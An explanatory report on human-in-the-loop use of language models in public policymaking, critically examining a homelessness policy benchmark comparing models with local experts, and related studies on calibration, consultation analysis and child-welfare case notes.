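# Human-in-the-loop use of language models in public policymaking: what guidance asks for and what is missing

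## What does it mean to use a language model in policymaking with a human in the loop?

A language model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Officials in several countries now use these models for policy work, which means collecting and interpreting evidence, comparing options, and drafting rules or programmes that apply to a whole population. People who approve of this practice usually do so on the condition that there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the model's output before it takes effect.

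### How a language model produces text

A model builds its answer one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) draw two consequences from this in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, a short policymakers' guide from Stellenbosch University in South Africa. The pick is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. The probabilities come from the training text, so whatever that text leaves out will mostly be missing from the answer.

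This procedure does not check sentences against the facts. A likely continuation is often true, which is why the models are useful, but an invented figure comes out in the same fluent style as a real one. If an official asks how many people in a particular town sleep in their cars, a model may supply a number even if nobody has ever counted. Fourie and colleagues liken a language model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation instead of the correct result. The comparison somewhat understates how much current models get right, but officials still cannot judge an answer's accuracy by its confident tone, and they need to know the subject to spot a plausible error.

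### What officials use the models for

Fourie and colleagues divide policymaking into four functions, and governments have found a use for language models in each.

*Collection* means finding relevant material in more text than a team could read. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, says that Singapore's government gives its officials an assistant called Pair Chat, which helps them with research, emails and ideas. In *Why the policy profession must embrace AI*, Padfield (2025) says the UK government's AI incubator similarly aims for tools that distil the key information from hundreds of long documents.

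*Interpretation* means working out what the material says about the problem. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how officials now do this with a model. An analyst can paste a single consultation response into a chat window, or run a script that puts an entire archive through a commercial model. The script is far quicker, and it means no one has to look at most of the archive.

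*Synthesis* combines many documents into one view. For example, the UK government has a tool called Consult that groups replies to public consultations by theme. The Institute for Government reports that, according to the government, Consult is a thousand times as fast as human analysts.

*Drafting* has gone furthest in the United States. In January 2026, ProPublica reported on a Department of Transportation plan to write regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter had told more than 100 staff that the model could handle 80% to 90% of the writing. One official expected a draft rule to take no more than 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*, and the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished. In July, Newhouse (2026) reported concern in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency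 questions* that agencies would find their decisions harder to explain and defend.

The four overlap. Sorting thousands of replies into a dozen themes already involves some interpretation, because the software treats certain complaints as the same. A first draft can likewise implicitly put one political principle above another. The Institute for Government worries that an official who does not question such a draft may hand a minister a recommendation that rests on assumptions the minister would reject.

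Nobody knows how common any of this is. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity concerned with poverty, finds no systematic picture of where the public sector uses AI tools, even within central government, and even less information on whether they improve outcomes. The usual policymaking process, against which these tools would be measured, also varies in quality. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, writes that a good policy takes months of research, costing and consultation with people who know the subject, but has also more than once watched four men in a Downing Street room settle a policy overnight over pizza and beer.

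### A policy for everyone and a decision about one household

Suppose a city has residents who live in their vehicles. It could open a monitored car park where they can sleep safely, or it could fund grants that move them into stable rooms as tenants. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes this choice, in a scenario set in South Bend, Indiana, as part of a test of how far models agree with local experts on homelessness. Making the choice is policy work because whichever option the city picks will apply to everyone in that position, including people who arrive next year.

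A caseworker in St. Louis might have one place in transitional housing, which is longer-term and comes with support, and two households that want it. The household that misses out gets a bed in an emergency shelter. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) studied decisions of this kind in *Street-Level AI*. Households answer a questionnaire, a fixed formula turns the answers into a vulnerability score, and the caseworker considers the score but isn't bound by it. The caseworker's choice is an individual decision, meaning an official decision about one person or business. Software that makes such a decision, or helps an official make it, is automated decision support.

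The two cases differ in what the people affected can do. A household that loses the place can ask why, point out that the form has its income wrong, and ask somebody to look again. Legal protections are often designed for people in that position. In the European Union, for example, the right to an explanation of certain automated decisions belongs to the person whom the decision concerns (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). A driver who would have preferred a room to a parking space has no such decision to contest, because the city has decided nothing about that driver in particular.

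Individual decisions also come in large numbers, which makes a model's mistakes easier to find. Pokharel and colleagues compared models' rankings of real households with the official scores and with caseworkers' decisions. The rankings changed from one run to the next, disagreed with the scores, and predicted caseworkers' decisions worse than the scores did. But a city chooses its approach to vehicle dwellers perhaps once in a decade, so there is no large set of past decisions to test a model on. Le Coz and colleagues also told their experts that the scenarios had no single correct answer.

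The effects of a bad policy can also take years to appear. In Gilbert's example, Britain's Ministry of Justice launched a £3.7 billion probation reform in 2014 that paid private companies by results. Reoffending data took two years to arrive, and nobody could trace it to a particular company. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. No language model was involved, but the delay would be the same if one had been. An official who wrongly approves a model's policy advice may not learn of the mistake until the money has been spent.

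The two kinds of decision overlap. The rule that the most vulnerable household goes first is itself a policy. Medical triage often follows a different one, favouring the patient who stands to gain most. A model that helped write the scoring formula would affect every household that later filled in the questionnaire, without producing a decision about any of them.

### In, on and over the loop

Darapaneni and colleagues describe three common ways people relate to a system's output and how each tends to fail. The table applies them to the car-park choice.

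| Position | What the person does | In the car-park case | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each output | An analyst checks every summary and draft before it reaches the council | Approval becomes a rubber stamp as volume grows |
| On the loop | Monitors, and intervenes in exceptions | Software sorts residents' comments all week, and an analyst looks at the ones it flags | Attention fades, or there are too many alerts |
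| Over the loop | Sets aims and reviews overall results | A department head decides what the model is for and reviews its work each quarter | Problems come to light late |

Writers do not use these terms consistently. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) uses "human in the loop" for someone who receives exceptions and doubtful cases from an otherwise independent system, which is close to what the table calls "on the loop". In the paper's own system, the planner remains the main actor, an arrangement the paper calls "AI in the loop". The inconsistency is partly historical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action; and machine learning, where human feedback goes back into training. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues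 (2026) think the phrase now reassures people more than it informs them, much as "greenwashing" reassures them about a company's environmental record.

Baum and Laux (2026) offer a clearer test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A human is in the loop if the decision cannot be made without a human contribution, and on the loop if they stand outside the process and can stop or change its result.

Policy work nearly always has a human in the loop, because a council has to vote on the car park and a minister has to sign a regulation, whatever the model did beforehand. Passing the test is therefore little evidence that anybody involved before the vote was in a position to notice a mistake. Noticing mistakes requires meaningful human involvement, which is review by a person with the competence, time and authority to change the outcome. That person also needs some resistance to automation bias,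 the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that such review cannot work for language models as it does for older software. A narrow system produces a score, and the official only has to judge whether it makes sense given everything else they know. The St. Louis caseworker is in roughly that position. A general-purpose model produces the analysis itself, so to check a ten-page comparison of car parks and grants properly, an analyst would have to do much of the reading that the model was supposed to save. The paper concludes that an agency cannot have both the full labour saving and the full benefit of human judgement, and it calls the usual promise of both "incoherent".

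That is probably too strong for some tasks. Opening the sources a model cites takes far less time than finding them, and it will expose an invented report. But this check won't catch a study the model failed to find or a third option it left out of the comparison, and those omissions may matter more in policy work. ProPublica reports that a cybersecurity official at the Department of Transportation predicted that humans would end up monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions". In the table's terms, they would then be on the loop rather than in it.

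### Guardrails, experts and calibration

Le Coz and colleagues conclude that models could offer useful insights for policy if governments pair them with "responsible guardrails, contextual calibrations, and local domain expertise". Much of the other writing on the subject makes the same recommendations.

A guardrail is a technical or organisational limit on what a model may be used for, what it may be given or what it may output. Technical guardrails include filters that block certain answers. An organisational guardrail might be a rule that staff may not paste the records of named homeless people into a commercial chatbot, because the provider may store what users type or train later models on it. Fourie and colleagues list human review, alongside instructions and filters, among the limits an organisation can add when it puts a model to use. A department that reports having both guardrails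 and a human in the loop may therefore be counting the same safeguard twice.

Expert involvement means giving domain experts, people with professional or local knowledge of the problem, a part in the work, though how large a part varies. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) calls for subject experts to take the pivotal role in creating recommendations, with models in support. One reason the Institute for Government gives for involving experts, unrelated to catching errors, is that they know things that were never written down. Models learn from written material, which leaves out much of what decides whether a policy works, such as which parts of a hospital system staff have learned to game. In the car-park case, this might include which churches already let people park overnight, or whether local landlords would take a tenant who comes with a grant.

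Contextual calibration is the vaguest of the three. A workable definition is adjusting and testing a model so that its advice fits local conditions, law, language and priorities. In statistics, a forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but the word rarely has that meaning in the policy literature. Le Coz and colleagues never define their "contextual calibrations". Elsewhere in the same paper, "calibrating" means using one scenario they wrote by hand with experts as a reference point for the scenarios a model then generated. The closest they come to adjusting a model for a place is adding an instruction to the prompt that names the city and tells the model to take the location into account. Used this loosely, the term could cover anything from adding two sentences to a prompt to spending a year testing a model against local records.

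## How closely do models' policy choices match those of local experts?

The wording of the three demands quoted above comes from an experiment on homelessness policy. Le Coz and colleagues, at the United Nations University's institute in Macau and IBM Research, published it in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They gave language models and local experts the same policy dilemmas and compared the answers. In the revised version, GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, picked the same option as a local expert in 50% to 55% of cases, while two experts from the same city agreed in only 20% to 50%.

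The experiment is too small to show that the model does as well as a second expert would. Even a much larger experiment would leave open what it means to agree with experts who disagree among themselves.

### The dilemmas

The benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) has 170 scenarios. Forty are set in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, and ten "universal" ones name no city. In each scenario, a homelessness non-profit has to choose among four policies. One Barcelona scenario concerns €24 million of European recovery money. The non-profit can recommend 92 container micro-apartments on a single site, permanent flats in cheaper neighbouring towns, 600 rent vouchers with job coaching, or a resident-run land trust combining 50 cooperative apartments with urban farms.

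Each option carries one or more labels from the capability approach, a theory developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The theory judges a society by what people are actually able to do and be, not only by the resources they have. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason (planning one's own life); affiliation (living with others and having their respect); concern for other species; play; and control over one's environment. The labels let the researchers see what kind of benefit a model tended to favour, as well as which policy it picked.

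GPT-4.1 wrote all the scenarios except the handwritten Barcelona one. Its instructions were to think like a local expert, avoid unlikely events, offer four distinct options and label each one. The researchers then removed duplicates and corrected factual errors.

The experts were practitioners or scholars who worked closely with local non-profits. In the first version, one expert each from Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend ranked ten of their own city's scenarios and the ten universal ones, from most to least preferred. The revised version has two experts per city. Macau had scenarios but no experts.

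Six models answered the same questions: Granite 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Mini, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1. Excluding Granite, one of the smallest, any two models usually chose the same policy in 70% to 80% of the city scenarios.

### How often GPT-4.1 and the experts agreed

The table combines figures from both versions. "Same first choice" is the share of scenarios in which the model and the local experts ranked the same policy first.

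| Version | Who is compared | Scenarios | Same first choice | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4.1 and the Johannesburg expert | Local | 50% | 0.20 |
| First | GPT-4.1 and the South Bend expert | Local | 60% | 0.10 |
| First | GPT-4.1 and the Johannesburg expert | Universal | 20% | 0.13 |
| First | GPT-4.1 and the South Bend expert | Universal | 60% | 0.33 |
| First | The two experts with each other | Universal | 40% | 0.07 |
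| Revised | GPT-4.1 and local experts | Local | 50–55% | 0.28 in Johannesburg |
| Revised | Two experts from the same city | Local | 20–50% | 0.50 in Johannesburg |

Kendall's tau measures how similar two complete rankings are. Four options make six pairs, and two rankings agree on a pair if both put the same option higher. Tau is the number of pairs they agree on minus the number they disagree on, divided by six. If they agree on four pairs, tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

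The 0.28 in Johannesburg means that GPT-4.1 ordered slightly fewer than four of every six pairs the way the experts did. The two experts agreed with each other on four and a half of every six, and random ordering would match on three.

The experts' tau of 0.50 is higher than their first choices alone can explain. Experts who share a first choice agree on three of the six pairs of options, but the Johannesburg experts shared one in at most half of their scenarios. If they had ordered everything else at random, tau would have averaged about 0.17. They must also have agreed on much of the order below their first choices, and perhaps on which options would not work in Johannesburg. GPT-4.1 seems to have captured less of this agreement, which an official who looked only at first choices would have missed.

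South Bend's figures in the first version are odd in the other direction. GPT-4.1 shared the expert's first choice in six of the ten scenarios, which would give a tau of about 0.23 if the rest of the ranking were random, but the actual tau was 0.10. Le Coz and colleagues infer from this that the model and the expert had different underlying priorities. They could be right, but with only ten scenarios the difference is far too small to be evidence of that.

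### What ten scenarios can settle

With four options, a model that picked at random would share an expert's first choice 25% of the time. Over ten scenarios, random picking would give five or more matches about 8% of the time. It would give at least four, the number of matches for the two experts on the universal scenarios, about 22% of the time. Five matches in ten is consistent with a true match rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

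Pooling the cities helps somewhat. If GPT-4.1 matched half of the experts' choices in all three, that makes 15 matches in 30, and random picking would do that well only about 0.3% of the time. So the model was very probably not guessing. (This assumes that all four options were about equally attractive. If one or two in each set were obviously weak, two people who knew nothing about the city would also agree more than 25% of the time.)

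Comparing the model with the human experts is much harder. In the first version, GPT-4.1 "beat" the human baseline by matching the South Bend expert on 60% of universal scenarios, while the two experts matched each other on 40%, a difference of two scenarios. Researchers would need nearly 400 scenarios for each rate to reliably tell a true agreement rate of 50% from one of 40%, more than twice as many as the whole benchmark contains.

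A model may also agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other only because it gives conventional answers, and adding more scenarios would not fix this problem. Suppose that every dilemma has four options, one of which is mainstream. Each expert picks the mainstream option half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other three for reasons of their own. Two such experts will agree about 33% of the time. A model that always picks the mainstream option will match each of them 50% of the time, even if it uses no information about any city. This is close to the pattern in the revised results.

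### When the experts disagree

Some disagreement among the experts was likely, because Le Coz and colleagues asked them to use their ethical judgement as well as their local knowledge. In the first version, they compared only experts from different cities and suggested that each had a local context in mind even when a scenario named none. In the revised version, experts from the same city also disagreed at least half the time, which suggests that local context doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

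Two experts may disagree because they know different things about the city or because they care about different outcomes. Either of them might also give a different ranking next month. A model could help with differences in knowledge by bringing together what the experts know. But if they differ in values, the choice belongs to a council or a minister, and it makes little sense to ask whether the model was right. Asking each expert to rank the same scenarios again a few weeks later, and to explain any changes, would help distinguish these sources of disagreement.

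Experts also disagree on topics other than homelessness. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had pairs of business experts rank the same six models' answers to European management problems, and the two experts' rankings had a tau of only 0.34. Agreement rose to 0.43 when the rankings came from a checklist of points that a good answer had to cover. This suggests that policy benchmarks could be improved by scoring models on such points. Experts who cannot agree on the best policy may still agree that good advice on Barcelona has to mention a particular planning rule.

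Human agreement is also a reference point for models' performance rather than an upper limit, and *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) explicitly treats it that way. The paper tested how well models predict people's choices between pairs of Chilean policy proposals. The models were right 53% to 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they did worse than a simple predictor based on how popular each proposal was.

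### Safety first

The capability labels show that the experts and GPT-4.1 favoured different kinds of policy. The experts' first choices often supported practical reason (for example, through skills training or a say in how services are run) and affiliation (for example, through peer support). GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protected life, bodily health and bodily integrity. In the South Bend case from the previous section, it chose the monitored car park, while the expert chose grants to move people into stable rooms. Le Coz and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's choices as biased towards interventions that are safe and easy to scale up.

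If a model tends to recommend the option that reduces immediate danger, an official can ask it to argue for the slower option too. But the evidence for this tendency is thin. GPT-4.1 assigned the labels when it wrote the scenarios, so the finding partly depends on how it classified each policy's purpose. The researchers also told the GPT models to identify the capabilities at stake before answering, which may have affected their choices.

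One of the paper's examples does not fit this pattern well. In a Johannesburg scenario about an open-air drug scene, the expert's first choice was a surge of "broken windows" policing, meaning strict enforcement against minor disorder. GPT-4.1 ranked this last and chose a supervised consumption site, on the grounds that it would save the most lives. Yet the policing option was the one labelled with bodily integrity, which is supposed to be one of the model's priorities. The expert and the model differed on how to keep people safe, and perhaps on whose safety mattered.

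It is also a case where many people would side with the model. A benchmark that treats the expert's choice as correct marks GPT-4.1's answer wrong and would mark a recommendation for the policing surge right. Officials in Johannesburg might want to hear both arguments, but they could not use the score to decide which to accept.

### Two sentences about Johannesburg

The study tested contextual calibration only by changing the prompt. The researchers compared the first choices of the four non-OpenAI models with those of a Johannesburg expert on the ten local and ten universal scenarios. They then repeated the test with the two-sentence instruction about location mentioned earlier added to the prompt.

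In general, the models matched the expert more often on the local scenarios than on the universal ones, and more often with the extra sentences than without. The extra sentences helped even on local scenarios, which already described the city at some length, so the models had some relevant information that they did not use until the prompt directed them to it. Adding two sentences takes almost no effort, so an official might as well do it.

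This is weak evidence about the models' knowledge of Johannesburg. The comparison used one expert in one city and only ten scenarios, so one changed answer moves the result by ten percentage points. The universal scenarios are also a poor test of local knowledge, because they contain no local facts for the model to interpret. A model told that it is in South Africa may simply shift towards what people usually write about the country. That could bring its choices closer to a local expert's on average, even if it is still wrong about a particular neighbourhood.

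### The Barcelona simulation

Le Coz and colleagues then tried to find out whose policies would work better. They used an agent-based model, a simulation in which many software agents each follow simple rules. It had 80 agents and ran for 1,450 one-hour steps, or about two months. Each agent had 14 needs, such as food, shelter and friendship, each with a satisfaction level between 0 and 1 that fell a little every hour. At each step, the agent found its least satisfied need and chose the action expected to help most with it. A table set how much each of 11 actions helped each need.

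To simulate a policy, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read its description and changed a few numbers in this table. The researchers did this for three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had made different first choices. They ran the simulation ten times without any policy and ten times with each one. These are the average changes for the homeless agents, compared with no policy:

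| Scenario | Whose policy | Physical needs | Safety | Belonging | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1 | +0.019 | +0.032 | +0.021 | +0.037 |
| 1 | Expert | −0.004 | +0.026 | −0.036 | +0.027 |
| 3 | GPT-4.1 | +0.012 | +0.031 | +0.012 | +0.036 |
| 3 | Expert | +0.011 | +0.030 | +0.009 | +0.035 |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | +0.014 | +0.031 | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| 5 | Expert | +0.002 | +0.029 | −0.016 | +0.033 |

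The first version of the paper concludes that the model's policies showed "superior overall balance". In scenario 3, the model's and the expert's policies are practically identical. In the other two scenarios, the clearest difference is that belonging decreased under the expert's policy. This is surprising, because the experts tended to choose policies to promote affiliation. It most likely happened because the simulation could not represent what they had in mind.

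The table of needs and actions makes this fairly clear. The 11 actions include going to a grocery shop, begging, stealing food and going to a reception centre, but not living in a flat. Going to a reception centre is the only action that provides shelter, and sleeping on the street is the only one that satisfies the need for sleep. No action helps meet the need for family, which is part of belonging. Begging adds as much to an agent's status as investing in education does. All four options in the benchmark's first Barcelona scenario, about the €24 million, are ways of housing people, but DeepSeek-R1 had to express them as small changes to a world without homes.

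The changes were also small by design. The prompt required DeepSeek-R1 to change at least two to four numbers, typically by 0.01 to 0.03 each, and to focus on the needs the policy would improve. It did not allow the model to answer that a policy would have no effect. In its answers, all six policies raised safety by about 0.03 and self-esteem by about 0.03 or 0.04, which looks more like a result of these instructions than a fact about Barcelona.

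Running the simulation ten times accounts for chance events inside it, but not for the possibility that DeepSeek-R1 translated the policy badly. A better check would be to have several models and several people translate each policy, and see whether the ranking of policies stays the same. Until someone does that, the simulation gives no reason to prefer the model's advice to the expert's. Simulations in which language models play the citizens raise further problems, and *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues against using them for consequential decisions without clear limits.

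### A test that a model wrote

GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all of the scenarios and was also the main model the researchers compared with the experts. Le Coz and colleagues say in their revision notes that they clarified why the evaluation is not circular. There is a reasonable case that it isn't, since a model's ability to write four options doesn't mean it can predict how a person in South Bend will rank them.

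The experts could also rank only the options GPT-4.1 had generated. If someone in Johannesburg would have suggested a fifth, perhaps one involving a church or a landlord that no document mentions, the benchmark could not record it. In real policy work, deciding which options to consider is often harder than choosing among them, and a model's lack of local knowledge would do the most damage there. Because the benchmark tests only choosing from a list, it gives little support to the first version's claim that models can supply humans with alternative policies "at scale".

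The study was also conducted only in English, which is not the most widely spoken language in every one of the four cities. The researchers acknowledge this and say they want more experts and a simulation that covers more places and policies.

### What changed in the revised version

The revision is more cautious. The first abstract said that the results revealed "promising potential" for using language models in social policymaking. The revised abstract calls the analysis exploratory and reports variation between models and local experts before saying that the results suggest potential benefits. The first title referred to evaluating the models' "policymaking capabilities", while the revised title refers to evaluating them for policymaking to alleviate homelessness.

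The three demands appear in both versions, which differ slightly in the role they give local experts. In the first, local experts would help introduce guardrails and calibrations. In the revised abstract, local expertise is a third requirement alongside the other two. The revised wording is better because an expert who helps set up a system may no longer be there when it makes recommendations.

Neither formulation is a result of the experiments. The researchers did not compare models with and without guardrails, and they tested calibration only through the two extra sentences about Johannesburg. Because the experts and the models answered separately, the study cannot show whether an expert working with a model makes better choices than an expert alone, or would notice when the model was wrong. The demands are sensible precautions, given how much the answers varied, but the study does not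 show how much protection they provide.

### Tests of newer models

All six models in the homelessness benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available. The tests below are relevant to several of the benchmark's weak points, though none of them repeats it.

The best evidence on how much the restriction to English matters comes from Switzerland. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave leading models the official information on 48 national referendums in each of the country's four languages and asked them to vote. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the referendums and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on only 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. An English-only test may therefore be a minor limitation for some models and a serious one for others, and an agency would have to check the model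 it uses. Three of the four languages are major European ones, which leaves open how the models would do in isiZulu or Cantonese.

The same models matched the outcome of the popular vote in 60% to 98% of referendums, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest. These rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 50% to 55%, because a referendum has only two answers and records the choice of the public rather than of experts. The results may also have been in the models' training data. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on votes held after a model's release, but the check covered very few votes and provides little evidence about the newest models.

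The "safety first" result may not carry over to a real briefing, because it was measured on invented dilemmas with four options, and a model's apparent priorities can change with the form of the question. Barmettler found that models agreed most with left-wing parties on a questionnaire about general policy proposals, but most were closest to the centre when voting on actual referendums. Their questionnaire answers did not predict their votes. Two models voted No on 83% to 94% of the referendum proposals, whichever political side had made them.

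In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether models raise the right points without a list to choose from. They collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed US federal rules, then gave models a proposed rule and asked how it should change. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points made by real commenters. The models' criticisms were more general, with fewer citations and less first-hand experience than the real comments. Most of the models overlapped more with government commenters' claims (up to 68%) than with labour unions' claims (as little as 26%), and telling a model to play a particular kind of person did not remove the skew.

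A point that no commenter made may still be a good one, but an agency that asked a model what the public would say about a rule would miss much of it, and more from some groups than from others.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide a national social budget for Spain and for Germany, using prompts that described each country's problems. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 produced almost the same budget for both countries, Grok-4 changed its budget slightly, and only Claude Sonnet 4 adapted noticeably. On average, the models gave pensions about 15% of the money, compared with 40% to 45% in real European budgets, and gave housing about four times its actual share. Pensions are largely commitments that a government has already made, so it could not adopt a budget that ignores them, even though existing budgets, like experts'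 rankings, are not a correct answer. The experiment took place in April 2026, but all four models date from 2025 or earlier, and Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán want to see whether newer releases do better.

Claude Fable 5 is the strongest model in any of these tests. In Arnal and colleagues' study of management problems, experts judged that it solved 56.9% of 413 tasks, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 51.3%. Human experts' answers reached 92.4% on a subset of 33 tasks, but the design favoured them. They had also written the questions and the marking checklists, and had rewritten each question until an older model failed enough of its checklist. The models had no search tools or files. The gap between Fable 5 and a typical professional who had not seen the checklist is probably smaller than these figures suggest, and nobody has measured it for homelessness policy.

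## What would it take to fit a model's advice to local conditions?

In the homelessness benchmark, contextual calibration meant adding two sentences about Johannesburg to a prompt. An official who wanted to rely on a model's advice about one city would have to do much more, including a lot of testing.

### Two meanings of calibration

In the statistical sense mentioned earlier, a model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Checking this requires looking up whether its claims are true, which is possible for "the city owns this lot" but not for "the car park is the better policy".

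Policy papers usually use "calibrated" to mean only that the advice suits local conditions. For example, Pokharel and colleagues end their study of homelessness services by calling for "carefully calibrated hybrid systems", but they did not measure any model's confidence.

If half of all claims are true, a model that gives every claim a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Statistical calibration still helps an analyst decide which claims to check first, but it has to be measured locally. A model may be right about 90% of the housing-law claims it is 90% sure of in New York but far fewer in South Bend, because it had less text about South Bend to learn from.

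### Seven steps

Fitting advice to a place, in the looser sense, could involve these steps:

1. Supply local law and data, such as the zoning code, the shelter count and the budget.
2. Work in the languages that residents and the law use.
3. Have local experts write the test cases and say what a good answer must contain.
4. State the priorities the model should apply, such as helping the neediest first.
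5. Ask the same question many times, with the options reordered, to see whether the answer is stable.
6. Compare the answers with past decisions and, if possible, with how those decisions turned out.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

The stability step comes before the comparison with past decisions because an answer that changes from run to run cannot reliably match anything. Researchers have tried the first six steps in some form, usually two or three at a time and often on individual cases. None of the studies below includes the seventh.

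### Local facts in the local language

The most direct test of the first two steps on policy work comes from China. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) tested whether models could write policy recommendations as good as those in published research on social security. They started with the 61 papers that one Chinese journal published in 2024, dropped those with no new findings or thin recommendations, and randomly picked ten of the remaining 28 while keeping the topics varied. They removed each paper's recommendations, gave the rest of the text to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese, and asked for actionable proposals. Three experts then ranked the models' proposals and the original recommendations without knowing the source of each.

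DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on nine of the ten papers and second on the other. The human researchers ranked first once, second eight times and third once, and GPT-4o ranked last nine times. On social insurance for delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 gave specific contribution rates for low earners and cited a German scheme as an example to follow, while the human researchers stayed closer to general principles.

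Ke and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4o because its training suited China. That may be partly right, but DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and GPT-4o is not. DeepSeek-R1 might therefore have done better on German pensions too, and a test on another country's papers would help to settle this.

The comparison with human researchers has other problems. The experimenters used DeepSeek-R1 to condense the human recommendations into bullet points, so that the format would not give them away. Separate experts checked that the meaning had survived, but some persuasive detail may not have. The papers also appeared before DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025, so the model may have seen some of them in training. (One of the three researchers works for Baichuan, a Chinese company that develops language models.)

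The experts' comments are perhaps more useful than their rankings. The experts found DeepSeek-R1's proposals systematic and inventive, but costlier, riskier and harder to carry out than the human ones. The prompt had not mentioned a budget. GPT-4o proposed more care staff without addressing China's shortage of three million qualified carers. An official can quickly add a budget or staffing figure to a prompt, but has to know that it matters.

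Tests of what models already know about a country's policies are recent. *PolicyLLM* (2026) introduces a benchmark of policy understanding in Chinese and US contexts. *POLIS-Bench* (2025), which covers government tasks in two languages, describes evaluation in this field as at an early stage compared with law, finance and healthcare. A high score for a whole country would be weak evidence that a model knows one city's parking rules.

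### Documents that only insiders can read

A model given local documents may still misunderstand them. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed involved with it for so long. Each family normally has a service plan with activities to complete, such as learning to control anger, and caseworkers write notes about their dealings with the family. The researchers obtained 52,748 notes on 720 families. They used topic-modelling software to find the main themes, and Llama 3.1, a small model they could run without sending data to the cloud, to judge whether a note showed progress on a planned activity.

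For 100 of the families, one researcher also labelled all 6,031 notes by hand and consulted two colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones. The table compares Llama's labels with the human ones. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Length of case | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
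|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

Llama did worse on the longer cases, where staff would most have wanted help. Some of its errors came from local vocabulary. It did not connect a hospital's acronym or the term "Form 1" with mental health treatment, so it missed notes about the treatment in the plan. If a plan mentioned a "safety plan", which has a specific meaning in child welfare, Llama tended to accept any note about safety. The researchers had also removed names to protect families, which made it harder to tell which parent a note was about.

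A glossary might fix much of this, but other difficulties came from the work itself. In the longest cases, new problems often made the plan out of date. For example, a parent under house arrest cannot visit a child, even if the plan calls for improving their relationship. Staff also did not always agree on what counted as progress. One plan said that the parents should work with a mediator, but the caseworker ended up mediating between them, unwillingly and outside the job description. Colleagues at the agency thought that managers might call the notes about this mediation irrelevant, although caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. The agency has to decide which view a model should take, because no additional document would settle the question.

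The notes concern individual families, but sorting them is much like sorting replies to a public consultation, so similar failures probably occur in policy work. If a resident refers to a shelter by its nickname, a model could likewise leave that reply out of the count. Fourie and colleagues want models to produce patterns that people can review. The 6,031 hand-labelled notes give some idea of how much work a proper review takes.

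### Ranking households in St. Louis

*Street-Level AI*, the St. Louis study by Pokharel and colleagues, tested whether models' rankings were stable and whether they matched past decisions. It used assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people from 2021 to 2024. Models rank long lists unreliably, so the researchers showed a model a random 40% of all possible pairs of households, one pair at a time, and asked which household should get transitional housing.

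A method called Rank Centrality turned the answers into a ranking. It models a random walk from household to household that tends to move from the loser of a comparison to the winner, and ranks households by how much time the walk spends at each. Because the records were confidential, the models had to run on local machines, and the researchers chose two small ones, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B.

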